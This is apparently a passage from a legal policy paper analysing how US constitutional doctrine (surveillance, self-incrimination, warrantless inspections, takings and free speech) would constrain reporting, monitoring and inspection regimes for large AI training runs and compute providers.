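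The Court did not define the outer limit of the power. One of the companies warned that the FTC might next require reports from carmakers "which include filing automobiles", and the Court replied that the power stopped well short of that. The example is less absurd for AI, because a model is a set of numbers, called parameters, that a developer could attach to a report. But a court would probably see an order to hand over the parameters as a demand for the product itself, which raises separate questions about property.

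### Reports about customers

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could make banks keep records of transactions, even though it was mainly concerned with their customers, because the banks were parties to those transactions. The banks had challenged the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required them to keep copies of customers' cheques and report cash transactions above $10,000. A compute provider might object, as the banks did, that the government is really interested in its customers.

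The Court also let the government require banks to collect information they would not otherwise have asked for, because the requirement was limited and related to a problem Congress had identified. That reasoning supports requiring compute providers to identify their customers. A provider is a party to every rental and already records chip use to calculate the bill.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending these duties to American customers who use compute at frontier scale. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal had covered only foreign customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a stricter version in which providers would also check who ultimately owns the customer, who its key staff are and what it wants the chips for.

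A customer can easily evade identification at one provider by splitting its work among five, so that each sees only a fifth of it. Catching this requires a reporting threshold well below the legal limit and somebody to combine the providers' reports. The ownership check matters because five shell companies would otherwise look like five unrelated customers.

But setting the reporting threshold too low could raise constitutional problems. Justices Powell and Blackmun, who supplied two of the six votes in *California Bankers*, warned that a significant extension of the reporting requirements would raise difficult questions, because financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs. That concern applies much more strongly to a list of everyone who rented a single chip, which would include researchers, journalists and campaigners, than to a list of companies that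 rented thousands.

### A chance to object

Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand, according to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. Police could arrest a hotel operator who refused. In June 2015 the Supreme Court struck the rule down, five to four, because it gave operators no opportunity to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they were penalized for refusing it, a safeguard called precompliance review.

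*Patel* left the duty to keep the register in place and imposed a fairly light burden on officials. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, a written demand that needs no probable cause. An operator who objects can ask an administrative judge to cancel it, but most operators will comply. If the officer reasonably suspects that the operator will tamper with the register before the hearing, the officer can guard it until then.

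An American version of the British draft's customer register would need to give providers a hearing if they object to handing over the register. A hearing within 48 hours would take up to two days of a 29-day training run, which seems an acceptable delay to protect the scheme from a *Patel* challenge. Regular returns are less of a problem because a company that learns in January what it must file in April has time to go to court.

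Even so, large daily fines could make going to court too risky. In *Morton Salt*, the companies worried that the government might let ruinous penalties build up while avoiding a test of the order's validity, and the Court refused to say that judges would be powerless in such a case. The fine of nearly £7 million a day in the earlier example from the British draft makes this worry realistic. Congress could address it by suspending the fines while a company challenges a demand in good faith.

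The precompliance rule has an exception for closely regulated industries. The next section, on inspections, covers whether AI training could become one.

### Whose information is it?

*Patel* protected the hotels, but their guests were in a weaker position because of the third-party doctrine, the rule that people usually have no Fourth Amendment claim over information they voluntarily gave to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a bank customer could not object when the government obtained his cheques and deposit slips from his bank. In 1979 the Court applied the same rule to the phone numbers a person dials.

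Mobile phones created a problem for this rule, because phone companies now hold a record of nearly everywhere their customers go. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply the doctrine to a week of location records. It reasoned that these records reveal far more than cheques do, and that people don't really choose to share them, since a phone produces them automatically and modern life is hard to manage without one.

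The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around that time. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of location data did not count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's tracking feature. On 29 June 2026 the Court rejected both arguments, six to three, and held that police had carried out a search. It left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

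A customer would have great difficulty using *Chatrie* to stop its provider from reporting its total chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip used for one hour), because neither of *Carpenter*'s reasons applies to that total. It shows how much machinery a business rented, and the provider needs it to bill the customer. Using 10,000 AI chips is also not necessary for taking part in modern life.

A court would probably require a warrant before officials could get a customer's code or training data from the provider. Code stored on rented chips looks much more like a document in a rented office than a cheque handed to a bank. Justice Kagan's opinion also compared location records with emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when the files are on Google's servers. She made that comparison in passing and about individuals, so it doesn't settle how the law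 treats a company's files.

Other courts may read the recent cases more narrowly. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, cited the case as a sign of how aggressively some courts still apply the third-party doctrine to digital data. But the ruling came before *Chatrie*, and search records are arguably as revealing as location data.

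### The Stored Communications Act

Congress has given cloud customers some protection beyond the Constitution. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, which describes most compute providers. They may not give a customer's files or account records to the government except in ways the act permits. The main ones are:

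| What officials want | What they usually need |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, payment method, and length and type of service | A subpoena |
| Other account records, probably including chip-hours | A court order based on specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation |
| Contents of the customer's files | A warrant |

The Stored Communications Act's text lets officials obtain the contents of some communications with less than a warrant, such as a subpoena. However, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for emails, and large providers now generally insist on warrants for stored content.

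The table includes no standing duty for providers to report every large customer's chip use to a regulator. An agency that created this duty by regulation alone would be requiring providers to break the 1986 act. Congress would have to write an exception into the statute that required the reports, which would be simple to draft but easy to overlook.

The act has gaps that help a regulator. It doesn't protect a developer that runs its own data centre, because no outside provider holds the records. It may not cover a data centre built for a single client, because such a centre doesn't offer a service to the public. It also doesn't stop officials from asking the customer directly.

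### One return and one demand for code

Suppose a provider's quarterly return names a customer, gives its usage as 7 million chip-hours and states its purpose as "training a language model". The threshold is 10^25 operations. Using the chip speed from the first section, and assuming the chips achieve 40% of it, a regulator can estimate the compute:

7,000,000 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations a second × 0.4 ≈ 10^25 operations

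The customer's 7 million chip-hours put it right at the limit of 10^25 operations. The regulator can ignore customers who used fewer than about 2.8 million chip-hours, because even at full speed, chips of this type would need that many to reach the limit with this provider alone. The return can't show whether the 7 million hours went into one run or 50 small experiments.

This return should be lawful if Congress has authorised it, because it is short and relevant and contains facts from the provider's own business. Under *Miller*, the customer has no Fourth Amendment claim over those facts. The customer's stated purpose is less useful than the other entries, because the provider usually knows only what the customer told it.

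Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably identify the type of work and the amount of compute without looking at a customer's code or data. But finding out what training data a developer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, requires direct access to the code and data. Because these are the customer's most valuable secrets, officials would probably need a warrant to get them from the provider, and a regulator investigating a civil breach usually can't get one.

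Officials would do better to subpoena the customer. The *Morton Salt* test applies to a company's own records, the customer can object before facing a penalty, and officials don't need a warrant. The customer will learn about the investigation, however, and might delete records. Officials can reduce this risk by first using the Stored Communications Act to require a provider to preserve records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek legal process.

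Technology might eventually make the demand unnecessary. Heim and colleagues described "confidential computing" services that could let customers prove particular facts about a training run while keeping the code and data secret, but they thought this needed more research.

### Watching the chips while they run

A quarterly report may arrive two months after a 29-day run has finished, so officials need more current information to stop a run in progress. They can get it in several ways.

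A location check measures how far away a chip could be. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. Slow or indirect network connections make the chip seem farther away than it is. The check can help find smuggled chips, but it doesn't show what they are computing.

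Workload classification uses a provider's data on power, network traffic and chip activity to identify training runs. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model under cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work, and it performs worse when a run is spread across providers.

A classifier that is 95% accurate can still produce mostly false alerts if few of the jobs it checks are training. If a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of them training, a classifier that misses 5% of training jobs and wrongly flags 5% of everything else will flag 95 jobs correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about one alert in six is right. If half of the jobs are training, 95% of the alerts are right. A judge deciding whether an alert amounts to probable cause would therefore need to know how much of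 the data centre's work is training. And since much training is lawful, even a correct alert isn't evidence of a crime unless the run is over the limit.

Power data are easier to collect, because electricity companies already meter every data centre, but they are less specific. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, whereas the 29-day run drew ten megawatts or more. Power readings would reveal a run as large as the 29-day one, but climate simulations and financial modelling can produce similar readings. Ansari found no published study that measured how often power-based detection gives false alarms.

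The most direct way to monitor a training run is to count operations on the chip. Nvidia's H100 chips already have performance counters, but these were designed for debugging, and a chip's owner can access them through its software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A ban that took effect in 2027 would therefore have to rely on provider records.

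### Heat, electricity and cameras

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the leading case on detecting activity from outside a building, federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house to look for heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, although the device showed only warm patches on the walls and no private activity. Pointing an infrared camera at a data centre would detect heat in much the same way.

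But *Kyllo* was about a home, where Fourth Amendment protection is strongest. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Court let environmental officials photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, though it said more sophisticated equipment, such as satellite technology, might require one. An aerial heat survey of industrial buildings is closer to *Dow* than to *Kyllo*, so it would probably be lawful without a warrant, but a device that revealed the details of individual computations might not be.

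In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a city utility conducted a search by recording each home's power use every 15 minutes, because the readings could reveal when people were at home and what appliances they used. The court found the search reasonable because the city wanted the data to run its electricity network, not to prosecute anyone. The judges warned that shorter intervals or easier access for police could change the result.

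The city in *Naperville* owned the utility, so the government was collecting the electricity data itself. Most data centres buy power from private companies, and officials could argue that *Miller* lets them obtain those companies' records. A data centre's electricity data also reveals nothing about anyone's home life. But if a ban carried prison sentences, the data could be used in criminal prosecutions, the kind of use that worried the *Naperville* judges. Collecting electricity readings from homes would raise much harder questions.

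A recent case about gun shops is more helpful to the government. California requires licensed gun dealers to make continuous video and audio recordings of their premises and keep them for at least a year. Dealers and gun owners argued that a search began as soon as the cameras were on. On 27 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held in *Richards v. Newsom* (2026, published on Law.co) that no search occurs until the government obtains the recordings or physically intrudes. Judge Lee dissented on other grounds.

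On this reasoning, Congress would not be carrying out a search if it required every large data centre to log its chip use and keep the logs for a year. To obtain the logs, officials would normally need only a subpoena that the data centre had a chance to object to. A live feed to a government office would be different, because officials would receive the data as it was recorded. If the feed contained only a provider's billing totals, the third-party doctrine might still cover it. A developer monitoring its own chips would have a better argument that the feed was a continuous search, because it has shared nothing with a third party.

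The dealers also argued that the law had turned them into agents of the state. The court rejected this, partly because many shops already had cameras, and cited *California Bankers* for a similar point about bank records. The argument would be stronger if the government told a provider to open its customers' files and look for illegal training, because the provider would then be carrying out the government's search, much like the railways that tested their workers' blood and urine in *Skinner*.

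Congress has faced this problem before with images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report the images they find but explicitly does not require them to search. Courts have relied on that distinction in treating companies' own searches as private. The British draft similarly requires providers to report suspected offences without requiring them to read customers' files. An American bill should keep that distinction if its sponsors want to use the reports in prosecutions.

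### Confessing to a crime

The Fifth Amendment says that no person "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". Corporations do not have this privilege, so a developer that is a company can't use it to refuse to report an illegal training run.

The people who run a company can't use their own privilege to protect its records either. Randy Braswell, who owned and managed two small companies, argued that producing their records would incriminate him. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled against him, five to four, because he held the records as the companies' representative. Prosecutors may not tell the jury that he handed over the records, but they may use what the records contain.

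Engineers and executives can still invoke the privilege against self-incrimination when officials question them about their own conduct. An engineer could refuse to explain why she restarted a run after a stop order, even though her employer would have to produce the logs showing the restart. The government can compel her to answer if it grants her immunity, which bars it from using her answers, or evidence derived from them, to prosecute her. If all of a company's managers refuse to answer, the company must still find someone who can supply its information without incriminating themselves.

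Someone who trains models in his own name is better protected. Individuals rarely do training runs of 10^25 operations, but the 2023 order's threshold for biological models was only 10^23, which takes about 70,000 chip-hours on the earlier assumptions. At an assumed rental price of $3 a chip-hour, this costs about $210,000, which a wealthy individual could afford.

Even individuals have no Fifth Amendment privilege over some records that the law requires them to keep. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use the sales records of a fruit wholesaler who had broken wartime price controls. Later cases limited this required-records rule to schemes whose purpose is essentially regulatory, and to records that people in the business customarily keep and that have some public character. Logs of chip use would probably qualify if the law applied to everyone who trained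 large models and most of them were doing so legally.

The Court drew the limit in two 1968 cases. James Marchetti, a gambler, had failed to register with the tax authorities and pay a special tax on betting. Nearly all betting was illegal where he lived, and the tax authorities passed the names of registered gamblers to prosecutors. Miles Haynes had an unregistered sawn-off shotgun, and the law required registration mainly from people who had already broken other parts of the same law. In both cases registering amounted to confessing, so the privilege against self-incrimination was a complete defence to a charge of failing to register.

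A rule requiring anyone who conducts a banned training run to report it within 24 hours would have the same defect, because only criminals would ever have to file the report. An individual could avoid punishment for not reporting, although prosecutors could still charge him with the run itself if they had other evidence.

Congress can reduce the self-incrimination problem by requiring reports on training runs well below the ban's threshold, so that most people who file have done nothing wrong. It can also forbid prosecutors from using an individual's report against him for offences he committed before or at the time he filed it. After *Haynes*, Congress rewrote the firearms law to include such a restriction, and the Court upheld the new version in *United States v. Freed* (1971).

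Prosecutors could still use the provider's report against an individual customer. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Court explained that the Fifth Amendment privilege protects people from being forced to testify against themselves, and a customer is not forced to say anything when a provider reports 70,000 chip-hours.

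## When may inspectors enter a data centre or laboratory?

Inspectors may enter a data centre if its owner agrees, if a judge has issued a warrant, or if an emergency leaves no time to get one. A warrant for a routine check is easy to obtain, because officials don't need to suspect anybody of breaking the law. In a few closely regulated industries, inspectors need no warrant. Frontier AI may one day count as one of these industries, but at present a developer could probably convince a court that it doesn't. Congress can still get most of the benefit of surprise inspections by relying on warrants.

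### Warrants without suspicion

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court sided with Roland Camara, whom San Francisco had prosecuted for turning away housing inspectors several times because they had no warrant. He was living on the ground floor of an apartment building, apparently in breach of the building's permit. The Court reasoned that without a warrant, an occupant can't know whether an inspection is necessary, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has any authority. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), it applied the same rule to a commercial warehouse.

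The Court made administrative warrants much easier to get than criminal ones. Officials need only show that they chose the building under reasonable standards, such as the time since the last inspection or the type of building. A judge could therefore approve an inspection of a data centre because it holds 10,000 AI chips and nobody has inspected it for a year.

The government tried to avoid even this requirement in workplace safety inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), an inspector who had no warrant and had received no complaint about the firm asked to see the working area of an electrical and plumbing business, and the manager refused. The government argued that businesses would hide hazards while inspectors sought a warrant. The Court answered that a judge can issue a warrant after hearing only the government's side, so inspectors can still arrive unannounced. It also objected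 that the statute let inspectors choose whom to search and when, with almost no limits.

The safety law in *Barlow's* covered nearly every business in the country, but the Court still thought the burden of getting warrants was manageable. That reasoning fits AI well, because an AI inspectorate would have far fewer sites to visit.

### The industries that need no warrant

The Supreme Court has allowed warrantless inspections of liquor sellers, gun dealers, mines and automobile junkyards. It reasoned partly that people who choose to enter a trade with many special rules and regular inspections can't expect much privacy from inspectors.

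*New York v. Burger* (1987) set out the current test. Police asked a junkyard owner for his licence and his list of vehicles, and he had neither. They copied identification numbers from the vehicles and parts in his yard and found that some were stolen. The Court upheld the search. Under the *Burger* test, the industry must first be closely regulated, and the inspections must then meet three conditions:

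- a substantial government interest lies behind the regulation;
- inspections without a warrant are necessary to make it work;
- the rules on when, where and how inspectors may search are certain and regular enough to do the job of a warrant.

In the hotel case, *Patel*, the Court narrowed the exception. It noted that it had applied the exception to only four industries, and it refused to add hotels because nothing inherent in running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Licences, taxes and hygiene rules weren't enough, since most businesses have them.

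Lower courts have read the exception more broadly. The Institute for Justice's *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses* lists barbershops, funeral homes and taxidermists among the trades they have applied it to. The institute campaigns against such inspections, but its list suggests that the four industries are not a firm limit in practice.

A Kansas law let officials inspect boarding and training kennels without notice or a warrant, and Scott Johnson, who trains bird dogs, sued. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the Tenth Circuit drew four factors from the earlier cases: the history of warrantless inspections in the industry, how extensive and intrusive the regulation is, whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes, and whether the industry would threaten the public if left unregulated. The court sent the case back for a decision on the facts.

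Johnson won at trial. Judge Kathryn Vratil's ruling of 11 June 2025, reproduced in the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Johnson v. Smith* (2025), barred surprise routine inspections of these kennels without a warrant. She found that 34 years of inspections was a short history and that only nine states had similar rules. Kansas had also conceded that kennels are not inherently dangerous. Farm Journal's *Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional* reports that Kansas said it was abiding by the injunction.

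### Does frontier AI qualify?

The government would first argue that AI training is dangerous. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court said that a long history of regulation couldn't be essential, because new and hazardous industries such as nuclear power would then escape warrantless inspection. The Court referred to "enormous potential safety and health problems", so a government need not wait for a disaster. AI companies have helped to make this case. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier models like aircraft and drugs, noted that AI executives had publicly supported approval by a regulator.

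A developer would reply that people had died in mines before Congress regulated mining, whereas the harm from superintelligence is a prediction that experts disagree about. The Kansas judge required evidence of a "real need" that existed when the legislature acted. Congress could strengthen its case by holding hearings and writing detailed findings into the statute, though a court might still ask whether the findings concern models companies are training now or ones they might train later.

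The lack of regulatory history helps the developer. State laws on frontier AI are new, and officials have no established practice of surprise visits, whereas in *Burger* New York could point to 38 similar state statutes. A national AI framework published in 2026 also gives little warning of federal inspections. Its four pages of recommendations to Congress never mention the Fourth Amendment, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026).

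Congress could pass a detailed licensing statute, but ordering inspections wouldn't by itself make the industry closely regulated. When the Tenth Circuit decides whether an industry is closely regulated, it disregards the inspection power being challenged, since otherwise any such power would justify itself. Congress would need to impose substantial other duties, such as chip registration, security standards and record-keeping. AI's newness would help the government, because the Kansas judge asked whether kennels were a new industry when the state began regulating them, and frontier AI plainly would be.

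The exception is also hard to apply under a complete ban, because it is based on a business's choice to enter a lawful, supervised trade, and nobody could lawfully train models above the banned size. The regulated industry would have to be the companies that own or rent large numbers of AI chips for lawful work.

Congress should define that industry narrowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that more than 80% of data-centre power goes to work other than AI. If the law covered every data centre, a company hosting payroll software could fairly argue that it poses no special danger. The Fifth Circuit accepted a similar argument in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. Department of Commerce* (2023), when it rejected a rule requiring charter boats to carry satellite trackers and treated them as a separate industry from commercial fishing.

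The First Circuit reached the opposite result for Maine's lobster boats in November 2025. It upheld a state rule requiring boats with federal permits to carry a device that transmits their position whenever they are in the water. The court found the searches minimally intrusive and clear in timing and scope, according to Noyes (2025), *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats*. On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Associated Press, *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*).

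The lobster case is weaker support for AI inspections than it looks. The Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Brief in Opposition* (2026) explained that the lobstermen had conceded that their industry was closely regulated, so the First Circuit went straight to the three *Burger* conditions. An AI developer wouldn't concede this. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case also doesn't mean it agrees with the result.

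A data-centre owner could also use the lobstermen's argument about property. The exception for closely regulated industries depends on a reduced expectation of privacy, but under *Jones* the Fourth Amendment also protects property from physical intrusion. The *Thompson Petition* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to hear the lobster case, claimed that appeals courts disagree over whether this protection applies in closely regulated industries. The Tenth Circuit rejected the argument in the kennel case, reasoning that the older cases had treated inspections as searches and found them reasonable.

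Frontier AI probably isn't a closely regulated industry today. It could become one if Congress passed a detailed licensing law and companies worked under it for some years.

### What chemical and nuclear inspectors must do

The United States already admits foreign inspectors to private premises under two arms-control treaties. In both cases Congress passed a statute to protect the owners' constitutional rights. A treaty can't override those rights (*Reid v. Covert*, 1957).

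The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and lets an international organisation inspect chemical plants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, a visit goes through these steps:

1. The organisation notifies the United States. The American authority responsible for the treaty must authorise the inspection, and it gives the owner written notice stating the type of inspection, the reason for choosing the site and the inspectors' names.
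2. Officials ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none.
3. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials apply for an administrative warrant. They must show, among other things, that the treaty covers the plant and that the organisation selected it under the treaty's procedures.
4. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, officials need a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

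Foreign inspectors cannot enter on their own authority. An agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) must accompany them, presumably to guard against spying. Employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join a treaty inspection, which stops those agencies from using it to look for unrelated violations. The president may also refuse an inspection that could threaten national security.

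The nuclear statute, the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006, covers visits by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Officials again ask for consent and then seek an administrative warrant. The judge must be satisfied that officials chose the site either under a general plan with neutral criteria or because specific evidence suggests a false or incomplete declaration.

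| Inspection | Warning under the treaty | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, routine | Two to five days at most commercial plants | Administrative warrant |
| Chemical, challenge | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | Criminal warrant |
| Nuclear, additional access | 24 hours, or two hours or less at a site inspectors are already visiting | Administrative warrant |

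Two hours might be too short to get a warrant. The nuclear statute allows entry for these visits without a warrant or consent, but only as far as the Fourth Amendment permits. Congress thus left the courts to decide when such entry is constitutional, and they have had little occasion to do so.

The chemical statute is a good pattern for AI because it separates routine inspections from those based on suspicion. Clause 25 of the draft British bill covers both with a single power that requires no warrant. For most inspections, an American version could select sites by neutral criteria and use administrative warrants. It could reserve criminal warrants for tips about illegal training runs.

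But Congress couldn't apply the chemical statute to AI unchanged, because the statute generally keeps inspectors away from research data, and nearly everything of interest in an AI laboratory is research data. The ban on taking samples abroad, which the Senate demanded when it approved the chemical treaty, would be easier to adapt. An AI equivalent would stop foreign inspectors from leaving with a copy of a model but still let them read a chip meter or count racks.

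### A surprise visit under four designs

Suppose inspectors arrive unannounced at nine in the morning at a commercial data centre with 10,000 AI chips. They want to count the chips, read the usage logs and check for prohibited training runs.

If inspectors have no warrant and the owner refuses to let them in, the government has to satisfy the whole *Burger* test. Even if a court accepted that the industry was closely regulated, the government might fail to show that warrantless entry was necessary. The Kansas judge noted that a kennel can't repair a leaking roof in 30 minutes, though it can replace a chewed bowl. A data centre can't hide 10,000 chips in that time, but a developer can delete logs, or save the partly trained model and pause the run until the inspectors leave. Surprise is therefore important, but under *Barlow's* inspectors can preserve it by getting a warrant before they arrive.

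Congress could improve the odds by fixing the number and scope of visits. The mining law requires at least four inspections a year of each underground mine. At that rate, with visits spread evenly over the year, the chance that one falls during a given 29-day run is about 32%:

29 days ÷ (365 ÷ 4) days ≈ 0.32

Even frequent inspections would miss most training runs in progress. Much of their value would come from checking whether the chips and logs match what the company has reported.

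An **administrative warrant** is the safest design. Before the visit, officials show a judge their list of large AI sites and the neutral method they used to select this one, such as a quarterly draw. Once they have the warrant, the owner has no right to turn them away. Courts would very probably uphold this if the warrant limits the search to what the inspectors need.

That limit matters especially where one building serves many customers. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, distinguished objective measures, such as processing power and training time, from encrypted data, in which customers may keep a reasonable expectation of privacy. Inspectors could properly examine meters and cables without opening any customer's files. They might also look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests.

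**Consent as a licence condition.** Congress could treat acceptance of a licence to operate a large cluster of AI chips as consent to surprise inspections. A Kansas law treated acceptance of a kennel licence as conclusive consent to such inspections, and the judge struck that down too. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, and the kennel inspections violated the Fourth Amendment.

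A licence condition therefore can't make an unreasonable search lawful, but it can help to show that a search is reasonable. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Court relied partly on the fact that a gun dealer had accepted a federal licence knowing that inspections came with it. Inspection terms can be extensive. Nuclear reactor owners, for example, must give federal inspectors immediate access and rent-free office space on site. An AI licence with similar terms would be easier to defend if Congress had first created a body of safety rules comparable to those for nuclear power.

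Inspections are easier to defend before a licence is issued. Johnson didn't challenge Kansas's initial inspections, and the injunction left them in place. Congress could require officials to inspect a cluster before its first large run, when the owner expects them and has a strong reason to cooperate. It could also require licence holders to agree to admit inspectors who have an administrative warrant, which would take away no right.

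*Camara* itself allowed inspections without a warrant in an emergency. Firefighters don't need a warrant to enter a burning building, and police may enter without one to prevent imminent serious injury or the destruction of evidence. Inspectors could rely on this rule if a model was attacking a hospital's network from the data centre, or if staff started deleting logs when the inspectors arrived.

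An ordinary illegal training run would rarely qualify as an emergency. The run lasts weeks, while the parties in the Kansas case agreed that a search warrant there can take 15 minutes or less. Federal judges can issue warrants by telephone. Courts would ask why officials had not waited for a warrant. A statute that declared every run above 10^25 operations an emergency wouldn't change this, because courts look at the facts of each entry.

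The power also ends when the danger does. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Court let fire officials stay at a furniture store for a reasonable time to find the cause of a fire, and return the next morning because smoke and darkness had interrupted their investigation. It required a warrant for visits weeks later. Inspectors who entered a data centre to stop a cyberattack could secure the machines, but they would need a warrant to return and reconstruct the model's training history.

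### When an inspection becomes a criminal search

The bills would make some violations serious crimes, which complicates using administrative warrants. In May 2025, immigration officials in Texas asked for an administrative warrant to search locked rooms at a business, seize people without lawful status and investigate whether the business was employing them illegally. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused, as the legal blog Inside Privacy reported. He called the search "inherently criminal" because employers can now face criminal penalties for knowingly hiring such workers. He refused a similar application in June.

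In *Blackie's House of Beef v. Castillo* (1981), another court had allowed an administrative warrant for an immigration raid. At the time, employers faced no penalty for hiring unauthorised workers. Congress introduced penalties in 1986, and Edison thought this removed the basis for the earlier decision.

A developer facing inspection would cite the Texas ruling, since the Sanders-Casar bill provides for up to 20 years in prison. But if criminal penalties alone ruled out an administrative search, many ordinary inspections would be unlawful. The junkyard rules in *Burger* also carried criminal penalties, and the Supreme Court held that a state may address a problem through both regulation and criminal law. The Texas ruling is more persuasive if limited to its facts, in which officials were investigating a particular business for illegal hiring and wanted to seize people anywhere on its premises.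 It also came from a magistrate judge, so other courts don't have to follow it.

The purpose of the search is a better guide. Suppose inspectors select a data centre by lot to check its quarterly return. The return reports runs of no more than 8 × 10^24 operations, but the logs show one of 3 × 10^25. Up to this point the search is administrative, and prosecutors may use the logs as evidence. If the inspectors then want to search the engineers' messages to learn who ordered the run and whether they knew it was illegal, they are gathering evidence for a prosecution, and *Tyler* requires a criminal warrant. The logs should supply the probable cause.

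Visits based on a tip are more difficult. *Barlow's* allowed administrative warrants based on specific evidence of a violation, and such a warrant should still be enough for a tip about a missing form. But if an informant says that a company is secretly training a banned model, officials are investigating a serious crime from the start. They should get a criminal warrant, because a court might otherwise exclude the evidence and a credible informant may give them probable cause anyway.

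### Entry as a taking

A company that loses a Fourth Amendment challenge could still demand payment for the intrusion. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, and property rights include the right to keep people out.

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) strengthened this argument. California let union organisers enter farms to speak to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that this was a taking, even though the access was intermittent. A law that let AI inspectors visit 120 days a year looks similar at first sight.

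The Court tried to protect ordinary inspections with two exceptions. The first covers searches that comply with the Fourth Amendment, because owners never had a right to exclude an official making a reasonable search. An inspection under a valid administrative warrant should qualify. The second lets the government require access in return for a benefit such as a licence, if the inspections are closely connected to the risk of the licensed activity and proportionate to it. The Court said health and safety inspections would generally meet these conditions.

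A developer could object that permission to use its own computers isn't a benefit from the government. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court said much the same about selling raisins. It contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides, whose makers must disclose information to get permission to sell them. The government would therefore have to persuade a court that the licensed activity is dangerous to have an AI licence treated as a benefit, just as it would to justify warrantless inspection.

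Foreign inspectors would raise a new question because, like the union organisers, they aren't American officials. The government's best answer would be to follow the chemical statute and have its own officials authorise and escort every visit. Even if a court found a taking, it would usually order payment instead of stopping the inspections, and the payment for a two-day visit might be small.

Equipment that inspectors leave behind is a greater legal risk for the government. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), a New York law made landlords accept a cable company's wires and small boxes on their buildings, and the Court held that this permanent occupation was a taking even though it was small. A government-owned meter fixed to a rack of chips could also be a taking. The Court distinguished the cable equipment from equipment that landlords must install and own themselves,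 such as smoke detectors, so Congress could reduce the risk by making data centres buy and own their meters.

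## Is training a model protected speech?

Running a training computation is probably not protected speech in the United States, because it consists mainly of instructions to machines. The appeals courts that have protected computer code did so because people use code to explain ideas to each other. No court has decided this question, and the answer depends heavily on how Congress words the ban. A cap on compute would probably survive a free speech challenge, but a ban on publishing training methods would probably fail.

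The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". A government that restricts AI development may affect four different activities:

| Activity | Example | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | A paper on a faster way to train models | Strong |
| Writing and sharing code | The training program, posted online | Depends on how people use the code |
| Running a training computation | 10,000 chips working for 29 days | Weak or none |
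| Producing outputs | A model's answer to a user's question | Disputed |

Speech protection for one activity doesn't automatically extend to a related one. A chemist may usually publish a paper about an explosive, for example, without gaining a right to manufacture it. A developer's lawyers would still try to tie training to speech by arguing that the research is speech, the code expresses the research, the run executes the code, and the finished model produces text.

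### The encryption and DVD cases

Courts first considered whether code is speech in disputes over encryption software, which the government then treated as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department required a licence for both the program and the paper describing it, and refused to give him one, according to Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

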